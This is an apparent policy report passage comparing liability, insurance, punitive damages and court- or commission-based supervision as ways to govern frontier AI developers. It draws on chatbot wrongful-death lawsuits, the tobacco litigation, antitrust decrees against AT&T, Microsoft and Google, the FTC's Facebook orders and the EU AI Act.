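Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. Frontier developers see unreleased models and internal test results, which mostly favours liability. Their advantage over officials is smaller for catastrophic risks, which developers cannot estimate reliably either. A regulator that examined every developer might even know more about those risks than any single company.

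Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to use liability for small harms and regulation for large ones. A major developer could pay for $1 billion in property damage, the smallest catastrophe that the FRONTIER Act covers, but not for a pandemic.

Companies escape suits when the harm is thinly spread, appears years later or is hard to trace. Harm from chatbots is fairly easy to trace because each conversation leaves a written record. But if terrorists downloaded a model's weights and used them to design a pathogen, investigators might never identify the model.

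Liability costs little to administer when accidents are rare, because courts act only when someone sues, while a regulator must also examine careful companies. But with only about five frontier developers, examining all of them would not cost much. Mass litigation can be expensive. Stephen Carroll, Deborah Hensler and colleagues at the RAND Corporation estimated in *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) that claimants had received only about 42 cents of each dollar that defendants and insurers spent.

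Taken together, the conditions favour liability for a single death or a data breach and regulation for a catastrophe.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected loss is $500 million, so a $200 million precaution that removes the risk is worth buying. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it is $150 million better off on average if it skips the precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $200 billion to lose.

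Strict liability does not solve this problem, because no liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Its managers might buy the precaution out of conscience or fear for their own lives, but not because of a possible lawsuit.

Google and Meta have large businesses outside AI whose assets a court could use to compensate victims. A younger developer's value consists mostly of the profits investors expect from future models, and much of that value would vanish after a catastrophe. Owners can also withdraw money before victims collect damages. The Sackler family withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, in the decade or so before the company filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

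### Insurance, punitive damages and a shared fund

Congress could require developers to buy liability insurance before they release a model, much as states require it of drivers. An insurer that priced the policy correctly would charge careless developers more, and it might also inspect them. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured.

But insurance only makes the precaution worthwhile for the developer if the cover is large enough. In the example, $100 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own assets raises its expected payment to $150 million, mostly in premiums, which is still less than the precaution costs. The developer would need more than $150 billion of cover before the precaution became the cheaper option. Hurricane Katrina, the costliest event in the history of insurance, cost insurers about $100 billion in today's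 prices, so few would sell that much cover to one company against a risk with no loss history. Some insurers are already withdrawing cover for much smaller AI risks. Since January 2026, standard forms from the data company Verisk have let American insurers exclude harm from generative AI from general business policies.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers do much less to reduce their customers' risks than people often claim. If an insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one and charges both the same, insurance may even make developers less careful.

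In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He therefore wants developers to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a smaller accident, the court would add a charge for the uninsurable risk that the developer took.

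In the example, the developer's assets would not cover $450 billion of the possible harm, an expected shortfall of $450 million. Suppose the same flaw has a 5% chance of first causing a $10 million accident. Dividing $450 million by 5% gives punitive damages of $9 billion for that accident. With these damages, the developer expects to pay about $500 million in total, so it buys the $200 million precaution.

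The calculation fails if the developer can prevent the small accident without preventing the large one. A $20 million filter that did so would cut the developer's expected payment back to $50 million. Weil acknowledges that companies might prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. But then a developer that had bought neither safeguard could argue that it owed no punitive damages because the cheap filter was the most cost-effective precaution.

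Current law differs greatly from this proposal. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, notes that plaintiffs must now prove negligence and that the law restricts punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is 900 times the compensation. Congress could at least give developers fair warning by enacting a clear formula, but it cannot repeal a constitutional limit. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not occur. If they put it at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award would fall from $9 billion to $900 million.

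Nuclear power offers a third approach. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies hesitated to build. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It has since revised the act, and in 2024 it extended it for 40 years. Each plant site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Nobody is legally bound to pay for harm beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

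The system easily covered Three Mile Island, for which insurers paid about $71 million. But Japan's estimate of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster is about ten times the American limit, so the public would bear most of the cost of a similar accident. The limit is also a subsidy of uncertain size. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million.

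A similar fund for AI would affect the careless developer less than its competitors. If five companies with $50 billion each had to pay for one another's disasters, the careless one would still expect to lose only $50 million, while its carelessness would cost the other four an expected $200 million in total. The combined $250 million exceeds the cost of the precaution, so the competitors would have a reason to insist on it or help pay for it. But they would need a way to see that the precaution was missing, which is hard in an industry where companies guard their methods from each other.

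| Arrangement | Developer's expected payment | Does it buy the $200 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $50 million | No |
| $100 billion of compulsory insurance | $150 million | No |
| Weil's punitive damages | About $500 million | Yes, unless it can cheaply prevent only the small accident |
| Fund shared by five companies | $50 million | Only if the other four can make it |

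### What courts have decided about chatbots

So far, most lawsuits over injuries from AI concern people who died or hurt others after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech and let a mother pursue most of her claims against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over her son's suicide. The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* did not establish that the chatbot caused the death, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true.

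Lawyers disagree about what the ruling established. Moody's, in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, tells insurers that the judge rejected the argument that the chatbot was a service. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as open. The two readings differ less than they seem to, because the judge treated design features, such as the lack of an age check, as parts of a product and kept them separate from the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

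The rulings against OpenAI have been mostly procedural. In February 2026, a California judge grouped several cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the twelve, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply* (2026) reports that in July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to at least 50. The San Francisco cases were still pending on 1 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

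In another case, a federal judge refused in April to pause a suit over a man's suicide while a state court considered a case over his killing of his mother, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On the same day, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked for about three weeks. His former girlfriend had sued the week before, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Private law can therefore act before harm occurs, at least when an identifiable person is in danger and asks a court for help.

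The most serious claims remain allegations. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI replied that his misuse of the service caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It also said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis lines and other help more than 100 times (AEI, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*). A jury would have to decide what he would have done without the chatbot, which can't be determined from chat logs.

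Forty-one lawsuits against OpenAI concern the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026).

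These suits depend heavily on whether the developer owed a duty of care. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient threatens. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* that the company has made a similar argument over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known the attacker's plans. A broad duty to warn might save lives, but it would also push developers to report many harmless users to the police.

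State governments can avoid some of these difficulties. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They can try to prove deception without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The suits cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa's claim concerns risks unusually close to those the frontier bills address.

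Rulings on social media may help plaintiffs in AI cases. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's award of millions of dollars against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor. The judge distinguished a platform's design from its content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the developer's design produces the words.

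### What the tobacco lawsuits achieved

Smokers began suing American cigarette makers in 1954, and for four decades the companies defeated or outlasted nearly all of them. The companies usually argued that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it. Rose Cipollone sued in 1983, and in 1988 her husband won the first jury award against a cigarette maker, $400,000. An appeals court overturned the award, and the family dropped the suit in 1992.

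In 1994 someone leaked internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Mississippi sued the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers. Other states followed. Because the plaintiffs were states, the companies could not easily argue that they had chosen to smoke. Minnesota's lawyers then obtained about 35 million pages through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The papers showed that executives had privately accepted for decades that smoking was addictive and caused disease, while publicly denying it.

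In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters, and keep many of the documents public. Cigarette prices rose at once. The share of high-school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, although taxes and public campaigns also contributed. Congress did not let the FDA regulate tobacco until 2009, 55 years after the first suits.

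Discovery could be as revealing in AI cases, because it uncovers emails and staff disputes that a published safety framework leaves out. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the two sides are already fighting over whether to seal more than 4,000 pages of the attacker's messages. The publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* has asked the judge to open the records, and she will hear the request on 17 December. But a company can keep its documents private by settling early. *Garcia* settled before trial, 15 months after the complaint, whereas the tobacco cases took far longer.

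### Liability alongside a regulator

Lawsuits come after the injury, but supporters of liability point out that developers respond to the prospect of paying damages long before anyone sues. This is true for harms they can afford to pay for. Courts can also relax the rules on causation when victims cannot identify who harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug did not know which company had made it, so California's Supreme Court let them recover from several makers in proportion to market share. The same rule could help victims who cannot tell which model an attacker used, but it would make careful developers pay for the mistakes of careless ones.

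Lay juries may misjudge technical safeguards, but judges might not decide very differently. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found in *The American Jury* (1966) that judges agreed with the jury's verdict on liability in 78% of civil cases.

Over-deterrence is a greater concern, because companies pay for the harm they cause but collect only part of the benefit they create. By the end of 1984, lawsuits had helped drive two of the three American suppliers of whooping-cough vaccine out of the market. Two years later, Congress created a compensation fund financed by a tax on each dose. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found that liability can both encourage and discourage innovation in medical technology. Limits on damages against doctors reduced the invention of new devices, apparently because doctors had less reason to buy safer ones. But when injured patients sued the suppliers of materials for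 implants, innovation in implants fell.

Supporters of liability disagree about how large a role it should play. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until Congress regulates frontier AI. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. By February 2026 he had combined strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages in one framework. His argument is convincing for harms that leave a solvent defendant and an identifiable victim, but for the largest risks it depends on punitive damages that courts cannot now award and on insurance that may not exist.

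Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, shows that combining liability with safety regulation is generally better than using either alone. The regulator sets a minimum that binds even companies with too few assets to be deterred by lawsuits, and liability encourages companies that know more about their risks than the regulator does to exceed it. The minimum can then be lower than it would need to be under regulation alone.

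Liability can push companies to exceed a regulatory minimum only if meeting that minimum does not protect them from suits. Some proposals would give certified companies that protection. American law is divided on whether federal approval blocks suits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug's warnings even though the FDA had approved them. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, it had barred many suits over medical devices that had passed the agency's strictest review, because the device statute contained an express preemption clause. An AI statute should therefore state whether federal approval blocks a lawsuit.

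A regulator can also prevent developers from weakening their published commitments in response to lawsuits. One family is suing OpenAI over a woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family's lawyers cite the company's published rules, which set a firm limit on reproducing copyrighted text but not on giving medical advice. They argue that OpenAI knew how to build the missing safeguard. Unless the law requires specific rules, other developers may conclude that vague ones are safer in court.

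## Courts and commissions over powerful firms

A court's involvement usually ends once a defendant has paid damages, but a judge can also order a company to change how it does business and supervise it for years. A legislature can put a whole industry under a permanent commission. The United States has tried both with companies that had grown too powerful for ordinary lawsuits to control. Most of those cases concerned prices and competition, and one concerned privacy. The companies understood their own technology far better than the judges and commissioners did, and any overseer of frontier AI would face the same difficulty.

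### Railroads

Under the common law, which judges develop case by case, a "common carrier" such as a ferryman had to serve anyone who asked and charge a reasonable price. American courts applied these duties to railroads. But customers had to sue to enforce them, and farmers who were overcharged a few dollars rarely did. Judges also had no good way to calculate a fair price for one load of grain, because the same track and stations served thousands of customers.

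The railroad network grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, according to Caputo, and many towns depended on a single line. Railroads often charged those towns more for a short trip than they charged for a longer one on a route with competition. Safety law also lagged behind the industry's growth. After one train hit another near Boston in 1871, killing 29 people, the railroad was liable for negligence, but an investigation found that it had broken no existing law.

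Illinois turned to price controls, starting with the companies that stored grain in Chicago. Nine firms controlled the city's 14 big grain elevators and agreed on prices. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld the state's cap by seven votes to two, reasoning that the elevators were private property "affected with a public interest." It upheld state limits on railroad rates at the same time. The state did not have to show that any company had broken the law. In 1934 the Court dropped this special category and let states set prices in any industry if they had a reasonable purpose.

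The Supreme Court confirmed in 1886 that states could not control rail trips that crossed their borders. Congress responded the next year by creating the five-member Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). The ICC could examine railroads' books, compel testimony and demand uniform reports, so it soon had better information than any court. But it had to sue to enforce its orders, and railroads could withhold evidence from the commissioners and then present it to a judge.

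In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to set future rates. By 1905 the Court had ruled for the railroads in 15 of the 16 commission cases it had decided. Caputo quotes a historian who concluded that these rulings made the commission "a mere collector of data."

The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates after a complaint. The commission's orders now took effect without a lawsuit, so a railroad that objected had to sue. In 1910 Congress also let the commission suspend a proposed rate increase while it investigated. During the same years, the courts stopped asking whether the commission's decisions were wise and mainly checked whether it had held a fair hearing and had evidence. This was an early form of the review that agencies face today.

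The 1910 law also created a specialist Commerce Court to hear challenges to the commission's orders. In January 1913 the Senate removed one of the court's judges, Robert Archbald, over business deals he had sought from railroads with cases before him. Congress abolished the court later that year. Judges on a specialist AI court would face the same temptation, since nearly every case would involve one of a few very rich companies.

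Critics later accused the Interstate Commerce Commission of protecting the railroads. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, had advised a railroad president against trying to abolish it, because it satisfied the public while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal." Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads had wanted federal regulation all along, to end their price wars. Albro Martin replied in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the commission had refused so many rate increases before the First World War that it deprived the railroads of investment.

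Martin's evidence makes it hard to argue that the early commission served the railroads. That description fits its later decades much better, although by then it often protected trucking and barge companies too. From 1935 a new trucking company had to show that the public needed its service, and existing carriers could object. In 1961 the Southern Railway built larger grain cars and asked to cut its rates by about 60%. Competing carriers protested, and the commission did not allow the full cut until 1965, after losing in court.

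By that time trucks had long since ended the monopoly the commission was created to control. Congress removed most of the price controls in 1980 and abolished the commission at the end of 1995. Under ARI's proposal, an AI regulator would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so lawmakers would have to ask much sooner whether the original problem still exists.

### AT&T and Judge Greene

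When the Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, the company provided more than 80% of American telephones and nearly all long-distance service, and made most of the equipment. The government alleged that AT&T used its control of local lines to obstruct competitors in long distance and equipment. After almost a year of trial, the two sides settled in January 1982. Judge Harold Greene approved the settlement that August as a consent decree, which made it a court order. On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies.

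The regional companies still had local monopolies. To stop them from repeating AT&T's conduct, the decree barred them from selling long-distance service, making equipment or offering "information services," which roughly meant storing or processing data for customers. A company could ask for an exception, but it had to show no substantial possibility that it would use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market.

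Greene ruled on such requests for more than a decade. He had learned a great deal about the industry from the trial, but he had no engineers, so he depended for information on the companies, their competitors and the Justice Department, which reviewed each request first. Some requests waited for years. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had engineers but could not change the decree, so the country had two telephone regulators with different powers and sometimes different views.

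In 1987 the Justice Department, after commissioning a long study of the industry, recommended lifting most of the restrictions. Greene kept nearly all of them. An appeals court reversed part of that decision in 1990, and the following year he let the regional companies into information services, though he made clear that he thought this was a mistake. A judge who supervises one industry for that long gains expertise, but he also develops his own policy for it without having been elected to make policy.

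Judge Harold Greene could enforce the AT&T decree by holding a company in contempt of court. He convicted NYNEX, one of the regional telephone companies, of criminal contempt and fined it $1 million over a computer service that he considered an information service, which the decree banned. In 1993 the appeals court threw out the conviction because the decree had not defined the ban clearly enough. A decree that told an AI developer not to train models with "dangerous capabilities" would invite the same defence.

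Congress ended the arrangement with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and Greene terminated the decree that April. The Act let the FCC decide when a regional company could sell long-distance service, based on a checklist of 14 requirements for opening its local network. It also imposed duties on local telephone companies that had never been part of the lawsuit.

Under the decree, AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about half in 1996. Much of that fall came from the break-up, which needed little supervision once it was done. The restrictions on the regional companies, however, needed constant rulings because the distinction between carrying a message and processing it kept changing. Most safety rules for AI would resemble those restrictions, because a court would have to keep deciding whether new models are too capable.

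### Microsoft's three experts

Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of ordinary personal computers when the Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in 1998. A trial judge found that Microsoft had illegally protected this monopoly, partly by squeezing out the Netscape browser, and ordered a break-up. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the main finding but overturned the break-up order. The Justice Department, under a new administration, stopped seeking a break-up and settled.

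The 2002 judgment barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted competing software. It also required the company to disclose how its own programs connected to Windows, and to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with servers. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly could not check these disclosures herself, so the judgment created a technical committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose one, and those two chose the third. The committee worked from offices at Microsoft, could read its source code, and hired engineers at Microsoft's expense.

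The committee's main job became testing whether another company could build working products from Microsoft's descriptions of its protocols. Engineers found so many errors and gaps that Microsoft had to start rewriting the documents in 2006. The judgment was due to expire in November 2007, but the court extended it until May 2011, mainly because the documents were still unfinished. A judge relying on Microsoft's assurances might well have let it expire in 2007.

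The committee was good at finding out whether Microsoft complied, but it is less clear that the work was worth doing, since checking compliance could not make a badly chosen obligation useful. William Page and Seldon Childers argued in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007) that the licensing programme was very costly and had produced little competition. Windows kept most of its market, and the serious challenge to Microsoft came from phones and web services.

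Its findings also had limited legal force. Under the 2002 judgment, nobody could use them as evidence in an enforcement proceeding, and committee members could not testify. If a dispute reached the judge, the government would have had to prove again what the committee had already found.

### Google's five experts

Google handles about 90% of American searches. In *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), the trial judge, Amit Mehta, writes that the company paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers for more than a decade to make it the default search engine. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* puts the payments at more than $20 billion a year. Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the deals were illegal. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying to be the default.

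Instead, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) limits default deals to one year. It also requires Google to share parts of its web index and data about users' searches with "qualified competitors," which may include AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* quotes the court's description of such data as "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage." Google must also syndicate its search results, meaning that it supplies them for these competitors to show their own users. In the first year, a competitor can use them for up to 40% of its American searches, and this limit then declines.

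A five-member technical committee oversees all this. The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and a majority of those three choose the other two. The judge makes the appointments and can remove a member whom one side accuses of failing in the job. Unless the judge agrees otherwise, members cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before they join, and cannot work for either until a year after they leave. A six-month rule for frontier AI would still let a monitor recruit engineers who had left a developer fairly recently.

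The committee may interview employees, copy documents, inspect offices and systems, and study Google's source code and algorithms. It reports to the government every three months for the first three years and must notify the government at once if it suspects a violation. Google pays the committee's bills, and failing to pay promptly is a violation. Unlike its predecessor at Microsoft, this committee can write reports that the judge may use as evidence against Google. But only the federal government and the states can bring a case to enforce the judgment, and the members may not speak publicly about their work.

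Google can object to any of the committee's recommendations. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta wrote that he was "wary" of refereeing minor disputes and sceptical of the parties' promise to bring him only important ones. Five months later he had to decide how much Google could see of the material other companies gave the committee. Google wanted everything the committee had considered, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) mostly limits Google to the information on which a recommendation relied, because wider access might deter companies from talking to the committee.

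Some of those companies also have a stake in how the committee works. *Designing the Technical Committee*, a blueprint for it by Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), has some contributors who work for the search company DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace. An AI monitor would also hear from competitors, and it could use their technical knowledge as long as it took into account what they stood to gain.

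Progress has been slow. In January 2026 Mehta approved the first three committee members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). The judgment took effect on 3 February and called for a draft syndication licence within 60 days. In May two committee seats were still empty. Later that month the committee had not yet set licence terms or privacy safeguards, and Google had shared no data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026).

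At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta expressed concern that the preparations were dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The next month the committee told him that Google could supply results to AI companies while preventing "grounding," in which a model bases its answers on material it has just looked up (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). This answer was useful because a judge could hardly settle the technical question alone, but it came almost a year after the judgment.

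Critics doubt that the remedies will do enough even when they are working. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, expects little from the one-year limit because no other company can outbid Google for the default position. He has more hope for data sharing and syndication, if the data is recent and the licences are flexible. Vaheesan (2026), whose institute supported the government in court, complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that judges found serious violations but left Google with the tools it uses against competitors.

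In a second case, over Google's advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused in September 2026 to break up the business and ordered six years of supervision, not the 15 the government wanted, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. Google will have both a compliance monitor and another technical committee, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Judges seem to have settled on expert supervision as the usual alternative to a break-up.

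An appeals court could still undo the search judgment. Google filed a notice of appeal in January (The News International, *Google files appeal to block data-sharing orders in search monopoly case*). In its opening brief in May, Google argued that it had won "fair and square" and that AI companies should get no data even if it loses. In July the government defended the ruling and asked the court to consider banning payments for default status (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*).

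Google filed its last brief on 19 October (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). Within days, the states asked the court to ban Google from paying to be the default, warning that it would otherwise remain free to buy "tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past violations (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The D.C. Circuit will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). In May, Mehta refused to pause data sharing during the appeal because none was about to start. The government must give the court 45 days' notice before any sharing begins, and Google can then ask again for a pause.

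### Facebook's broken order

The Federal Trade Commission can supervise a company without winning a trial. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so it negotiates an order that commonly lasts 20 years. The company admits nothing but has to pay penalties if it breaks the order.

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook, then approaching a billion users, of telling people they could keep information private and then sharing it. The order the commission finalized in August 2012 required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to run a privacy programme. An outside assessor, paid by Facebook and chosen by it with the commission's approval, had to review the programme every two years.

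The assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reported that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. The public did not learn how many people were affected until 2018, when Facebook said it was up to 87 million. The assessor had examined whether the controls operated as Facebook described them, which is the weakness of a compliance audit designed by the company being audited.

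The commission concluded that Facebook had broken the order and in July 2019 announced a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of the company's revenue the previous year. It was by far the largest privacy penalty the commission had ever obtained. A new 20-year order required an independent privacy committee on the board and made Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, personally certify compliance. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, whose dismissal later reached the Supreme Court, thought the case against Facebook should have gone to trial. In 2023 the commission accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the second order too.

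The threat of a penalty did not make Facebook comply with the first order. But that order made the $5 billion fine possible, because without it the commission would have had no obvious way to fine the company for the same conduct. Such orders can also apply directly to AI models. In 2021, after Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had misled users about its facial-recognition feature, the commission made it delete the facial-recognition models it had built with their photos.

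### What would work for AI developers

The powers of Google's technical committee would suit a resident examiner at a frontier developer. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, object that outside evaluators can "look and warn, but not stop." Google's committee cannot stop anything either, but a judge can punish Google for shutting it out, while a developer can withdraw access it granted voluntarily.

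A court that keeps jurisdiction can also respond to evasion without a new lawsuit. If Google violates the judgment before it expires, the government has four years after it expires to ask for an extension of at least four years. Once the government has proved an antitrust violation, the judge also resolves doubts about the remedy in the government's favour, an advantage that a regulator defending a new safety rule doesn't have.

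The biggest limitation is that a court can act only if a company has broken the law or agrees to settle an accusation. A model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law, as was the case with the railroad near Boston. The lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October could lead to a decree with a safety monitor. But a judge who found only that OpenAI had misled consumers would struggle to justify supervising how it trains models. A settlement could go further, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that a consent decree may include more than the judge could have ordered after a trial.

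A decree also binds only the defendant. If OpenAI had to delay a model for its monitor's tests, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI could still release theirs, and customers would have a reason to switch to less supervised companies. Covering all five would take five cases, perhaps before judges who disagreed. Enforcement also depends on officials who may lose interest after an election. The Google judgment reduces this risk by letting states enforce it too, provided they first consult the federal government.

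Court supervision also usually starts late:

| Company | Government's complaint | Main order in force | Supervision under it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1984 | 1996 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002 | May 2011 |
| Facebook (first order) | November 2011 | August 2012 | April 2020, when a new order replaced it |
| Google search | October 2020 | February 2026 | Due in February 2032 |

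Facebook's order took nine months because the company settled at the start. The others took between four and a half and nine years, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

Congress could avoid most of these problems by passing a statute that gives examiners the same access at every frontier developer without requiring a violation first. The railroad commission's first two decades show why access alone would not be enough. The commission could read the companies' books from 1887, but before 1906 a railroad could ignore its orders until a judge agreed with them.

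## The European Union and the United Kingdom compared

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets officials examine every frontier developer without first accusing anyone of a violation. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The United Kingdom has no comparable law, but government specialists at its AI Security Institute test the models that developers agree to share. Comparing the two helps to separate technical skill from legal power, since most American proposals would give both to the same body.

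### What the AI Act requires

The Act, as quoted by the European Commission, describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks." The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk," roughly what American bills call frontier models. Article 51 presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its capabilities. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary might lack that power.

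Under Article 53, every provider must document its model, pass information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack

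These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 92*). The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European AI companies. Its members may not take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. Commissioners therefore have more protection than their American counterparts have under *Trump v. Slaughter*, but these rules don't protect the AI Office from the commissioners themselves.

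### From an alert to a recall

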